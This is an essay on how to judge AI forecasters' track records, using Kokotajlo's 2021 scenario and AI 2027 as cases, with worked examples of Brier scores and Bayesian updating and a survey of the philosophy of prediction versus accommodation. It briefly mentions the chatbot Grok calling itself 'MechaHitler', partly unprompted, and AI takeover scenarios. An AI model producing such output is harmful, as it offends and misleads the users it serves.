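# Judging past AI predictions and what a forecaster's track record proves

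## What a forecasting track record is and why its meaning is disputed

A forecasting track record is all the predictions a person has made on a subject, together with what happened. People use these records to decide whom to trust about the future. Meteorologists have argued for more than a century about how to score forecasts. The problem is newer in artificial intelligence, where researchers disagree widely about where the technology is going. Outsiders can seldom settle the matter by examining the arguments, so they may check who was right before, but people who examine the same record often disagree about what it proves.

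The record of Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, is a good example. In August 2021 he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story of how AI systems, the companies building them and the public reaction might develop from 2022 to 2026. This was more than a year before the November 2022 release of ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduced most people to language models (programs that produce text by predicting it). OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, hired Kokotajlo about a year after he published the essay. He left in 2024, founded a research group called the AI Futures Project, and in 2025 published a second scenario, *AI 2027*, with the group. In his preface he described it as the continuation of the first scenario, which he had once meant to extend to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can do.

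The blogger Scott Alexander introduced the new scenario in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, and began by saying of the 2021 essay, "He got it all right." He then qualified this. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not mid-2024 as the essay predicted, and AI first beat humans at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2022, not 2025. The expected wave of AI propaganda had not come, and the predictions for mid-2025 onwards could not yet be checked. Alexander also dated the essay to two years before ChatGPT, though the gap was about fifteen months. He was not a neutral judge, since he had helped write and publicize *AI 2027*, which he disclosed to his readers.

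The accuracy of Kokotajlo's 2021 essay matters because it bears on how far to trust *AI 2027*. In Alexander's summary of *AI 2027*, AI systems that write code speed up AI research itself during 2027, and AI far beyond human ability follows by early 2028. In 2025, readers could check the older essay but not this forecast. Clara Collier, who interviewed Kokotajlo for the magazine Asterisk, called the 2021 predictions "frighteningly accurate" in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). She told him that she found parts of *AI 2027* implausible but that his record made her uneasy about thinking so, and she asked how much it should change her mind. He replied, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either," which is surely correct but rules out only the extremes.

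### Predictions, probabilities and scores

A prediction here is a statement about the future that later events can show to be true or false. Resolving it means deciding, under stated criteria, whether the event happened. Some predictions are easy to resolve. In the story written by Kokotajlo's group, the leading AI company reached $18 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2025, and OpenAI actually reached about $20 billion, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Another of the group's predictions was harder to resolve. It said that chatbots in ordinary use would cause no further incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, and a footnote excluded behaviour that users had deliberately provoked. In July 2025, the chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", partly at users' prompting and partly not, and the graders could not say whether this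 counted.

A probability forecast gives the chance that an event will happen, such as an 80 per cent chance of rain. One dry day does not refute that forecast, but over many forecasts the stated probabilities should match how often the events happen. Forecasters call this match calibration. When a well-calibrated person gives each of a hundred events an 80 per cent chance, about eighty of them happen. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) uses a format that makes calibration easy to check. In each of five categories, including video games and mathematics, it gives AI about an 80 per cent chance of managing one task by the end of the year and about a 20 per cent chance of managing a harder one. If these forecasts are well calibrated, AI should manage about four of the five easier tasks and about one of the five harder ones.

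The Brier score combines calibration with boldness in a single figure. It is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an event that happens counts as 1 and an event that does not counts as 0. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and only the first event happens. The squared gaps are:

- (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
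- (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36
- (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09

The three squared errors add up to 0.49, so their average, the forecaster's score, is about 0.16. Lower is better, and this beats the 0.25 that anyone would get by answering 0.5 to every question. But three forecasts are very few, so each outcome affects the score a lot. The same forecasts would have scored about 0.10 if the second event had also happened, and about 0.36 if none of the three had.

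Brier, a meteorologist at the United States Weather Bureau, proposed the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He wanted a measure that forecasters could not improve by misstating their beliefs, and the squared gap has this property. A forecaster who believes that rain has a 70 per cent chance can expect a penalty of 0.21 if she says so, and 0.30 if she claims certainty to look decisive. In one series of 85 forecasts that Brier tabulated, rain fell on only about half of the occasions given a chance of 80 per cent or more, and his score penalizes that kind of overconfidence.

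Brier also worked out what a forecaster with no skill would have scored, and a score means little without that comparison. His formula counted the gap for "rain" and the gap for "no rain" separately, so his figures are twice those on the scale above. Ten actual forecasts scored 0.19. It had rained on three of the ten occasions, and someone who simply forecast a 30 per cent chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42.

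AI forecasters have no climate tables from which to take such a baseline. The nearest substitute is an imagined person, here called the informed guesser, who knows what the field is discussing but has no special foresight. Forecasting skill is then a lasting ability to predict better than the informed guesser. Much of the dispute over Kokotajlo's essay is about how well the informed guesser would have done in 2021.

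### Three responses to the essay of 2021

Alexander and Collier consider the hits strong evidence of skill, because a detailed story offers many chances to go wrong. Kokotajlo told Collier that a fully worked-out narrative is far less likely to be true than a few specific claims, and that reality had stayed closer to his than even he expected. Alexander reminded readers that at the time, someone who tried hard could get a language model to add single-digit numbers correctly only a little more than half the time, and that Kokotajlo had still produced something an unsuspecting reader might take for a slightly garbled history of the years that followed. The AI Futures Project, in its description of Kokotajlo, its director, also claims that the scenario "held up well". Praise from colleagues should count for less than praise from outsiders, but some outsiders have praised the scenario too. Collier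 admired its accuracy with evident reluctance, and Spicer (2025), in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, judged over half of the predictions for 2022 to 2024 entirely correct.

On a stricter view, none of this counts as a track record. The pseudonymous forecaster Jotto999 (2022) argued this in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, which criticized Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Jotto999 compared him with a financial pundit who keeps predicting trouble, declines to say when, and takes credit after every fall in the market. On this view, only forecasts that are numerical, unambiguous, recorded in advance and reasonably numerous can show that someone predicts well. Kokotajlo's essay partly meets this standard, since it was publicly dated and tied events to particular years. But it tells one story and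 gives few probabilities, so nobody can compute a calibration curve from it. Kokotajlo conceded to Collier that his predictions about chip factories were not quantitative enough for anyone to judge how wrong they had been.

Critics of this strict standard fairly reply that anyone who dismisses a forecaster's loosely worded successes must also dismiss his loosely worded failures. In practice, most people want to use informal predictions as some evidence. Supporters of the standard are right that informal predictions are much easier to select and reinterpret afterwards, which is a reason to give them less weight, though hardly none.

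Others accept that Kokotajlo made correct predictions but deny that they were remarkable. His own account offers them some support. He told Collier that he had kept asking what the obvious next step would be. For example, a model that predicts text well can learn to generate it and become a chatbot. A chatbot can then learn to write notes to itself before it answers, and several such systems can check one another's work. He thought he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years. He has also recalled that acquaintances at the leading AI companies found the essay about right when it appeared. If so, a small community shared his foresight, and he was the member who wrote it down. An outsider would still have done well to listen to him in 2021, but would have no reason to rank him above his peers. Kokotajlo replies that people make unusually good predictions by paying attention to the right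 things while others ignore them, and then extrapolating plainly.

### Accuracy, difficulty and future reliability

People arguing about a forecaster's track record tend to conflate three questions: whether a prediction came true, whether it was hard to make, and whether the forecaster will be right again. Each question needs different evidence.

One can check whether a prediction came true by comparing its wording with events, but the outcome doesn't show how hard the prediction was. That depends on what informed people expected at the time. *AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, described a leading AI company that keeps a written document of goals and rules for its models. The group later graded this as true, and added that it had already been true on the day of publication and that "this was an easy one". A prescient prediction, by contrast, is a true one that informed people at the time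 thought unlikely or had not considered.

Spicer's grading at first separates correctness from difficulty. He gave each prediction a mark from 0 to 2 for correctness and another from 1 to 5 for difficulty, where 1 meant the thing was already common knowledge and 5 meant there was no trend to go by. He then multiplied the two marks, which loses some of the distinction. A fully correct statement of what experts already agreed on gets 4 (2 × 2), the same as a near miss on something well above trend (1 × 4), although the two results are quite different evidence about a forecaster.

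Whether a forecaster will be right again depends on the person and the next subject. A hard prediction can come true by luck, or for reasons the forecaster did not foresee. Kokotajlo expected that 2025 would bring AI agents able to use a computer and browse the web, and it did. He also expected developers to get there by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, coding and web-research problems instead. His prediction about products was therefore correct, but it is weaker evidence of how well he will reason in his next forecast. That forecast, *AI 2027*, extends fewer years ahead, as Kokotajlo pointed out to Collier, but it passes through more changes in the technology. Alexander, though enthusiastic, wrote that the team did not expect to be as lucky again.

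Some of the disagreement disappears once accuracy, difficulty and trust are treated as separate questions. "He got it all right" is a claim about accuracy, but it appeared at the top of an article introducing a new forecast, where readers would naturally take it as a reason for trust. The insider objection is about how difficult the predictions were and doesn't dispute their accuracy. A person can consistently believe that the essay was accurate, that much of it would not have surprised people in the field, and that its author deserves somewhat more trust than most.

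### What changes in a fast-moving field

Forecasters of distant technology usually die before their predictions can be graded. Spicer mentions an earlier assessment of Isaac Asimov's predictions, which were made 36 years ahead on average. AI predictions can often be graded within a year or two. By early 2026 the AI Futures Project had graded its predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the measures it could quantify was roughly 65 per cent as fast as in its scenario. Harris (2026), in *How did Leopold do?*, had the AI model Claude check a well-known essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner less than two years after it appeared. *2025 in AI predictions* lists forecasts that failed within months, including a claim that AI would score 75 per cent on a test called Humanity's Last Exam by the end of the year. The best result was 37.2 per cent. An AI forecaster can therefore build a track record while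 people still care about it, provided that someone writes the forecasts down first.

Counting hits can mislead, however, because many predictions depend on the same trend. Kokotajlo told Collier that in 2021 he had looked at how quickly companies were enlarging their models and had extrapolated from that. If the trend continues, predictions about model size and training cost tend to come true together, and a reader who counts them separately counts one good judgement several times. In the grading of *AI 2027*, for example, seven of the fifteen quantitative predictions concerned computing power. The graders put progress at 75 per cent of the predicted pace when they averaged all fifteen, but at between 58 and 66 per cent when they averaged within each category first, so that computing power counted only once.

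A forecaster who is right about AI's performance on technical tests can easily be wrong about its effects on the world. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* discusses a survey that asked about both. According to the AI Futures Project, respondents expected a score of 88 per cent on a leading test of software repair, close to the actual 81, but underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two.

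Fast progress also makes it harder to judge how bold an old forecast was. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote that hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots by 2026. By the time of his interview with Collier, he put the number in the billions, and a forecast that would have struck most readers as extravagant now looks timid. He suggested to her that readers ask how the story would have sounded to them in 2021 and compare that with how *AI 2027* sounds today. The test is sensible, but it relies on people remembering how little they knew at the time, and they are not good at that.

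## How much a correct prediction should raise confidence in the forecaster

A correct prediction is evidence of skill only to the extent that skilled forecasters are more likely than other people to make it. If an informed guesser would almost certainly have made it too, it does little to distinguish a skilled forecaster from a guesser. Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief given new evidence, can be used to calculate how much confidence in the forecaster should rise.

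Imagine 1,000 people who write about the future of AI, of whom 100 are skilled and 900 are informed guessers. The odds that any one of them is skilled are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. Each now makes a vague prediction, of a kind that comes true 70 per cent of the time for skilled forecasters and 50 per cent of the time for guessers. We should expect 70 skilled people and 450 guessers to turn out right. Among those with a hit, the odds of skill are therefore 70 to 450, which is 1.4 times what they were before. In general:

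*odds of skill after = odds of skill before × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the forecaster is skilled, divided by its probability if the forecaster is a guesser. Here it is 0.7 ÷ 0.5, or 1.4. The correct prediction raises the probability that the forecaster is skilled only slightly, from 10 per cent to about 13 per cent.

Suppose instead that everyone makes a sharp prediction, one that names a product, a figure and a year, and that skilled forecasters are right 20 per cent of the time and guessers 2 per cent. About 20 of the 100 skilled forecasters and 18 of the 900 guessers will then be right, so someone who is right is slightly more likely than not to be skilled. The likelihood ratio is 0.2 ÷ 0.02, or 10.

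### Seven vague hits against three sharp ones

Misses enter the calculation in the same way. A miss on a vague claim has a likelihood ratio of 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 0.6. A miss on a sharp claim has one of 0.8 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.82, and so costs the forecaster less, because nearly everybody misses sharp claims. To judge a whole record, one multiplies the ratios together. Take one forecaster who makes ten vague claims and gets seven right, and another who makes ten sharp claims and gets three right:

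- ten vague claims: 1.4⁷ × 0.6³ ≈ 10.54 × 0.216 ≈ 2.3
- ten sharp claims: 10³ × 0.816⁷ ≈ 1,000 × 0.242 ≈ 240

If both forecasters began with a 10 per cent chance of being skilled, the one with vague claims now has a chance of about 20 per cent and the one with sharp claims about 96 per cent. Hit rates alone would rank them the other way round, since the vague forecaster was right 70 per cent of the time and the sharp one 30 per cent. Even ten vague hits out of ten would multiply the odds of skill by only 29, and six out of ten would leave them almost unchanged.

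Multiplying in this way assumes that the predictions are independent. If we suppose that a forecaster is skilled, or that she is guessing, the result of one prediction must not change the chances of the next. Predictions that all depend on one trend break this assumption, so 240 would usually be too high for them.

Judging a forecaster's skill also requires counting the misses. Eric Barnes (2009), in *The predicting community*, recalls the astrologer Jeane Dixon, whose most famous prediction was the assassination of President Kennedy. She also made many predictions that failed, which the public largely ignored. On the figures above, one sharp hit multiplies the odds of skill by 10, but adding 29 sharp misses to that hit divides the original odds by about 36.

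Of course, nobody has measured the 2 per cent or the 20 per cent, and the argument rests on them. The figure for the guesser matters most. Keep the record of three sharp hits in ten, keep the skilled forecaster's chance at 20 per cent, and change only what the guesser would have managed:

| Guesser's chance of each hit | Odds of skill multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 240 |
| 5 per cent | 19 |
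| 10 per cent | 3.5 |
| 20 per cent | 1 |

By contrast, if the guesser's chance stays at 2 per cent and the skilled forecaster's varies between 10 and 30 per cent, the result varies only between about 70 and 320. So two readers can agree about every outcome in a record and still differ enormously about the forecaster. Readers of Kokotajlo's 2021 essay can disagree in roughly this way. When he recalls that acquaintances at the leading AI companies found it about right at the time, he is in effect giving readers a reason to use a lower row of the table.

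The starting odds also need defending. If only one writer in a hundred were skilled, the record of three sharp hits would mean a 71 per cent chance that the writer was skilled, not 96 per cent. Philosophers of science have a similar worry about successful theories. In *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation* (2022), Barnes cites the objection that one cannot infer a theory's truth from its success without knowing how often people propose true theories.

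### Predicting a fact and explaining it afterwards

Many people who comment on AI earn their authority by explaining, often very well, what has already happened. Philosophers of science have long asked whether such explanations should count for as much as predictions. In *The Paradox of Predictivism*, Barnes imagines someone who inherits a small fortune and interviews two financial advisers. Both can explain in detail why prices moved as they did over the past five years, but one gave his account before the five years began and the other gave hers after they ended. Many people find it obvious that the adviser who spoke beforehand is the better choice, although both accounts fit the same prices.

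Philosophers call the view behind this preference predictivism. It holds that evidence supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it than if someone built the theory to fit it (accommodation). Many philosophers reject predictivism, mainly because of a problem Barnes calls "biographicalism". If predictivism is right, judging a theory requires knowing facts about its author's life, such as what she knew and when. That seems absurd, since the theory and the evidence are the same no matter who proposed the theory or when.

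The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) quotes John Maynard Keynes, who called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". Keynes thought that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the evidence usually have other grounds for it, and that these grounds make it credible. If they were only guessing, he thought the timing did not make the hypothesis more credible.

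These are good objections to giving a theory extra credit when we can examine the theory and all its grounds ourselves. They are much weaker when we are judging a person, because the forecaster's biography is then the subject of the inquiry and can hardly be excluded. If Keynes is right that a successful prediction usually has some ground behind it, a reader who cannot see or assess that ground may still infer from the success that it exists.

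Strong predictivism is the view that prediction is better in itself, while weak predictivism is the view that it is only a sign of something else that matters, such as a sound method. Trusting a forecaster for her record requires only the weak view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Roger White regards that view as uncontroversial. In *Predictivism*, Swinburne holds that timing is normally irrelevant but allows that it matters in abnormal cases where the background evidence has a special character.

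### What 99 coin tosses show about a method

Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, defends predictivism with a coin example. A note-taker watches 99 tosses of an apparently normal coin, reads the results back and predicts heads on the hundredth. In a separate experiment, a predictor calls all 100 tosses before the first one, including heads on the hundredth, and the first 99 come out as she said. People to whom Maher put the example thought the note-taker had about an even chance of being right about the last toss, while the predictor was almost certain to be right.

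This follows from the odds formula. Someone with a perfectly reliable method would call every toss correctly, and a guesser would call half of them, so each correct call doubles the odds that the predictor has such a method. Ninety-nine doublings multiply the odds by about 6 × 10²⁹, which is enough to overcome almost any initial doubt. But the note-taker would have read back those 99 results correctly whether or not he had a reliable method, so his likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and the odds don't change. Maher builds this into his proof by assuming that any method, given the evidence, will produce a hypothesis that fits it.

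Someone who explains today why chatbots became popular is in much the same position as the note-taker. The explanation may be true, and we may learn a good deal from it. But everyone offering an explanation already knows that chatbots became popular, so getting that fact right is not evidence of foresight.

The example is extreme because Maher allows a method to be only perfect or random, and a single wrong prediction would rule out perfection. People who forecast AI are neither perfect nor random. Maher later allowed for degrees of reliability, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the result still holds. In his account, however, a correct prediction raises confidence in the method that produced it, and therefore in other predictions made by the same method. A forecaster who extrapolated spending on computers in one essay and speculated about politics in the next has used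 two methods, and the success of one is little evidence for the other.

Maher's historical example is Dmitri Mendeleev, who in 1871 published a table of the chemical elements with gaps in it and described in detail three undiscovered elements that would fill them. Chemists were sceptical, but after others had found two of the three, now called gallium and scandium, they came to expect the third, which Winkler discovered in 1886. Maher points out that the 1871 table already covered 62 elements, and that two more could not by themselves have changed so many minds. Chemists had previously ridiculed the method of looking for patterns among the elements. In 1866 someone at the Chemical Society asked Newlands, who also used this method, whether he had tried putting the elements in alphabetical order. Maher thinks that after the two discoveries chemists had begun to trust the method.

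Historians disagree about whether Mendeleev's predictions had this effect. Glymour sets out the dispute in a review of Barnes's *The Paradox of Predictivism* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Stephen Brush found that textbooks cited the periodic table more often as its predictions came true. Eric Scerri and John Worrall replied that many of those textbooks did not mention the predictions, and neither did the citation for Mendeleev's Davy Medal. Barnes answers that such texts need not state what persuaded their writers. Glymour calls this glib, and suggests that a philosopher with a theory about how people reason might run experiments. The coin example therefore supports the principle better than Mendeleev's case does, because we know what a guesser could have done with the coin.

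### When a successful prediction adds less

Maher's thesis can fail if a reliable method is less likely than a random one to produce a prediction. He thinks this isn't a problem in Mendeleev's case, because a bold prediction suggests confidence, and confidence is at least no sign of a bad method. That may be true of chemists, but in public debates about technologies such as AI, people who know little sometimes commit themselves more readily than people who know how much can go wrong. Suppose guessers are twice as likely as skilled forecasters to publish a sharp claim. Then publishing one halves the odds that the forecaster is skilled, and a sharp hit multiplies the original odds by 5, not 10. The hit is still evidence of skill, but the forecaster should get no extra credit for boldness.

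In a reply summarized by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marc Lange altered the coin example so that the 99 results strictly alternate between heads and tails. When the note-taker and the predictor both continue the pattern, we trust them about equally on the hundredth toss. Lange concludes that the original contrast depended on whether the 99 results seemed to belong together, so that some of them were evidence about the rest, rather than on prediction itself. A random-looking list seems to be a set of unrelated facts until somebody predicts it, and then we suspect a hidden connection.

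This seems right about the hundredth toss, and it also applies to AI. When a trend in computing power is public and regular, anyone can predict the next point, and it hardly matters who noticed the trend first. But the two people in Lange's case still differ, because only the predictor called an alternating series before seeing any tosses. If the coin stopped alternating, one would still rather ask her than the note-taker. A forecaster's record matters most when public trends are no longer a guide, but that is also when her old method is least certain to work.

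Worrall objects on other grounds in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, arguing that Maher has found no scientifically significant role for the order in which theory and evidence arrive. Worrall thinks it matters whether the evidence was needed to settle something the theory left open. His example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, is the wave theory of light, which doesn't specify the wavelength of each colour. Physicists can calculate the wavelength of sodium light from the bright and dark bands it makes after passing through two slits. Those bands then support the version of the theory that includes that wavelength, but only for someone who already has other reasons to believe that light is a wave.

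Forecasters also leave some details open and fill them in later. Someone convinced that AI will soon transform the economy may adjust the date after each new model appears. The new models then help to set the date, but they do not support the conviction. By the same reasoning, an explanation given after the event is as good as a prediction if nothing was adjusted to fit the event. Worrall may well be right about that, but outsiders usually cannot tell how much was adjusted. They do not need to know this to judge a dated prediction.

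### Aiming well and fitting too closely

White's 2003 defence of prediction compares a theorist to an archer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument concerns why the theorist chose a theory that fits the evidence. She may have designed it to fit, or she may have been aiming reliably at the truth, meaning that her method gave her a good chance of getting the theory right. The theory's success is evidence of reliable aim if we know that she did not design it to fit, but not if we know that she did, because the design already explains the fit.

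White makes a stronger claim than Maher needs. He argues that prediction keeps some advantage even for a reader who has all the relevant evidence, because nobody fully knows how reliable their own instruments and ways of weighing evidence are. If so, people who have studied a forecast closely and found it unconvincing cannot simply ignore its author's record. White's argument therefore suggests that Collier's unease about doubting *AI 2027* was reasonable. How uneasy she should have been depends partly on how hard the author's earlier predictions were, because an easy success shows very little about skill. White's argument does not measure that difficulty, so we again need to estimate the chance that someone guessing would have been right.

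Hitchcock and Sober (2004) argue in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* that people can go wrong in how they build explanations. Most data contain some random error. A sufficiently flexible theory can match the errors along with the underlying pattern, and it will then do badly on new data. Statisticians call this overfitting. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Penny Predictor forms a theory from part of a body of data and accurately predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator sees all the data before forming hers. Annie could have overfitted all of it. Penny's success on data she had not used is some evidence that she avoided overfitting.

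One can sometimes check for overfitting directly. Hitchcock and Sober use a score due to the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how well a model will predict new data:

*score = log(probability of the data under the model's best-fitting version) − number of adjustable parameters*

A curve with eight adjustable parameters must improve the log-probability by more than six to score better than a straight line with two. If Penny and Annie propose the same theory, or if we can calculate both scores, the history of the theories makes no difference. The history matters only when we do not know what the theories are or how Penny and Annie arrived at them. Hitchcock and Sober therefore defend prediction in some cases but not others, and do not say which are more common.

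In arguments about the future of AI, it usually matters whether a claim was made before or after the evidence for it was known. These arguments often come as stories, and nobody can count the adjustable parameters in a story. But a researcher can still explain the past responsibly, for example by fitting a trend to results up to 2024 and then testing it on 2025 results that she left out of the fit. Accommodation, or building a claim to fit known evidence, may even be entirely safe. Barnes borrows an example from Deborah Mayo in which someone calculates a class's average test score from the list of its members' scores. The claim about the average is built to fit the list, and the list supports it almost as strongly as possible. We would believe the person who calculated it, though not because she had shown foresight.

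### Credit for the person behind the prediction

Of these philosophers, Barnes comes closest to addressing the question of whom to trust. He also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, so it explains his theory clearly but is not an independent assessment of it. He thinks the origin of a theory matters little compared with the basis on which someone endorses it. By his definition, a person endorses a theory by publicly giving it a probability that is at least as high as the onlooker's own, and high enough that the endorser would deserve credit if the theory succeeded.

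Suppose Eva learns that a scientist, Peter, endorses a theory before anyone has observed one of its consequences. According to Barnes, the endorsement suggests to her that Peter has reasons she may not know about, and if the consequence is then observed, his success supports those reasons and the background beliefs he argues from. When another scientist, Alex, endorses the theory partly because the consequence is already known, Eva learns less about the beliefs behind his judgement.

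Glymour, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, is unconvinced that Peter's endorsement alone should raise Eva's confidence. Peter may just be more optimistic than she is, and many people in the history of science have endorsed theories on what now looks like insufficient evidence. Glymour finds the argument about success much more convincing. The same distinction seems sensible for forecasts about AI. Forecasters risk little when publishing a confident forecast, so a reader who doesn't know the author has little reason to be impressed until some of it comes true.

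Barnes's theory also implies that the more firmly someone endorses a claim, the more credit they should get if it proves correct. This is hard to apply to scenarios, because an author may include an event either because he expects it or because the story needs something to happen that year. Kokotajlo's essay gives few probabilities, so readers cannot always tell how firmly he endorsed a prediction that came true. Even when the endorsement was firm, the credit has limits. Magnus (2011), in *Miracles, Trust, and Ennui in Barnes' Predictivism*, observes that we trust experts only within their expertise, and that we need background knowledge of our own to judge how far that expertise extends.

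Dellsén (2021), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that data are less likely to have been manipulated or fabricated when a hypothesis accommodates them, which is a reason to prefer accommodation. Forecasters seldom fabricate events, but some, like the AI Futures Project, help decide whether an event matches what they wrote, and they would naturally like it to. Even slightly generous grading can have a large effect. In the record of ten sharp claims, marking a single miss as a hit would raise the multiplier from about 240 to about 3,000.

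## Collecting the whole record, misses included

A forecaster's misses can count against her only if somebody has recorded them, and most records of AI predictions are selective. Admirers remember the hits and critics remember the misses, sometimes openly. When Ben Garfinkel listed failed predictions by Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2022, he told readers that he had deliberately picked bad examples. To avoid both kinds of selection, a collector has to decide which predictions to include before checking which came true.

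### Writing the rule first

The collector first chooses which sources and dates to cover, for example everything a forecaster published under her own name from 2021 to 2024, including interviews and recorded bets. Recollections make poor sources. In the discussion of *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, one reader remembered Yudkowsky saying at a party in March 2005 that an AI beating Go champions would be a sign of real progress, but had never written the remark down before. The memory may be accurate, but people are far more likely to remember such a remark after the Go program AlphaGo succeeded than one about something that never happened. Another reader recalled that Yudkowsky had bought shares on 23 March 2020, the day the market reached its low for the year. A third looked in a public registry of bets and found two that Yudkowsky had lost and none that he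 had won. Two bets are also too few to make a track record, but a registry is a better source than memory because it lists both wins and losses.

The next step is to set an inclusion rule for deciding which statements count. A workable one might be "every statement about AI that gives or implies a date and that later events could show to be false". In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, Spicer used a looser rule for Kokotajlo's essay, noting anything in the parts about 2022, 2023 and 2024 that one could reasonably state as a meaningful prediction. He even included "The hype is building" as a claim about 2022. Another reader might well produce a different list using this rule. But Spicer applied it to everything in those three parts, so he included awkward claims as well as those that had plainly come true.

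The collector should copy the exact words with their date, keep any paraphrase separate, and date any later edits. Kokotajlo predicted that the chatbot market would grow faster than the 30 per cent a year that an article had projected, in a note he added the day after publishing. A delay of one day hardly matters here, though a delay of a year would. *Grading my 2024 AI predictions* handles dates and edits fairly well. It lists all of its author's predictions for 2024 from a document written on 8 January that year, and discloses slight edits on 24 February. The author candidly calls the wording "mostly unedited", but an untouched copy would serve readers better.

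Claims that nobody can settle should also stay in the record. In *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?*, Kannan, Banafar and colleagues (2026) followed up 1,000 forward-looking statements from the documents companies file before first selling shares to the public. Human annotators judged that the companies had fully delivered on 36.9 per cent of them. They marked another 29.7 per cent as indeterminate, for instance because the evidence was insufficient or the relevant period had not ended. Dropping the indeterminate claims would raise the share delivered to about 52 per cent, even though the number delivered would not change.

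### Scenarios, hints, bets and changes of mind

Kokotajlo offered his essay as one way that events might go, and Spicer acknowledged that it was not meant as a list of concrete predictions. It still seems better to include every dated event in a scenario than to leave scenarios out, because leaving them out would also exclude the hits, which are why people cite the essay. Labeling these events as part of a scenario would let readers work out the record with and without them.

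It is harder to decide whether hints and rhetorical questions belong in the record. In April 2022, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that collects probability forecasts, moved their estimated date for an early form of general AI about five years earlier. Yudkowsky asked publicly whether a forecast of what their estimate would be in three years would be saner. A month later the date moved earlier by about the same amount again. In the comments under *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, he claimed his question as a successful advance prediction. Eli Tyre replied that if the estimate had not moved, Yudkowsky could have said that he was only asking, though more likely everyone would have forgotten the remark. Tyre's reply suggests a good rule, which is that a hint belongs in the record only if people would have counted it as a miss had things gone the other way.

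Jokes and endorsements often fail this test. *2025 in AI predictions* includes Yudkowsky's remark that five years until the end of humanity would be a lot of time, and notes that he called it partly tongue-in-cheek. An earlier edition, *2023 in AI predictions*, includes people who mentioned others' predictions in a way that might imply agreement, and notes that this reading is uncertain. Such entries help show the mood of the period, but they should not count for or against the people quoted.

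A conditional claim belongs in the record with its condition. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, said in 2025 that if the trend of the past six years continued to the end of the decade, AI systems would be able to carry out month-long projects on their own. If the trend breaks, the claim will be neither right nor wrong, and the collector should mark it void. The number of void claims is worth reporting, because a forecaster who attaches conditions to every claim can rarely be wrong.

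For bets, the collector needs the odds as well as the result. One of the two bets Yudkowsky lost was at even odds, but in the other he staked 1 against his opponent's 20. Anyone who thinks an event has more than about a 5 per cent chance should accept those terms, so losing such a bet is only weak evidence of bad judgement. He also has an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan about whether the world will survive until 2030. A reader pointed out in the discussion of *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* that the odds on an apocalyptic bet are not a measure of the bettors' confidence, because nobody can collect winnings after the world ends.

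People also change their minds before the outcome is known, and they should. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project gave 2028 as a rough median for when a leading company would have an AI that could do any coding task its best engineer could do, but faster and more cheaply. *2025 in AI predictions* records a projection by Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, that an "automated coder" would arrive in May 2031. The two milestones may not be identical, but both dates belong in the record. If 2028 passes without such a system, the original forecast will have been wrong, even if the revision was sensible. A forecaster who stops mentioning a claim has not withdrawn it. Kannan and colleagues use a separate label, "reversed", only when there is explicit evidence that a company abandoned a claim.

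### How strict should the standard be?

Jotto999 would regard much of this effort as wasted on informal claims. In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, he requires forecasts to be recorded in advance, unambiguous, numerical and numerous. Each requirement blocks a way of getting undeserved credit. Forecasters who don't record their predictions in advance can choose them after the event, and if the wording is unclear, they can also choose what it meant. If they gave no probabilities, nobody can tell a firm belief from a passing thought. And a handful of good forecasts may be luck.

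Jotto999 was especially worried about wording. He had heard people say that the arrival of general AI would be too dramatic for anyone to dispute, and he thought this wildly overconfident. Even the main Metaculus question on general AI had ambiguities that could have made it impossible to resolve. He also dismissed Yudkowsky's claim to have come off better than the economist Robin Hanson in their debate about whether AI could improve itself explosively, calling it opinion after the fact.

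The discussion that followed supports him on this point. Zack M. Davis found one statement by Hanson that looks plainly wrong, a prediction that AI would learn to use CYC, a hand-built database, well before ordinary human writing. The AI researcher Paul Christiano thought Yudkowsky's views had held up better overall. But he also thought one of Yudkowsky's central ideas, that a small group could quickly take over the world with AI, looked even less likely than before, since AI development now meant billion-dollar projects. So the verdict depends on how much weight each part of the debate gets, and nobody had agreed on that beforehand.

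Jotto999's own post also shows how easy it is to leave out part of a record. He first wrote that Yudkowsky had several times "claimed" to have a great forecasting record. Kokotajlo objected that the quotations did not show this, so Jotto999 changed the word to "implied". He also added a bet between Yudkowsky and Christiano after another reader noticed it was missing. He made both corrections openly, but anyone who saw only the first version would have had a less complete picture of Yudkowsky's record.

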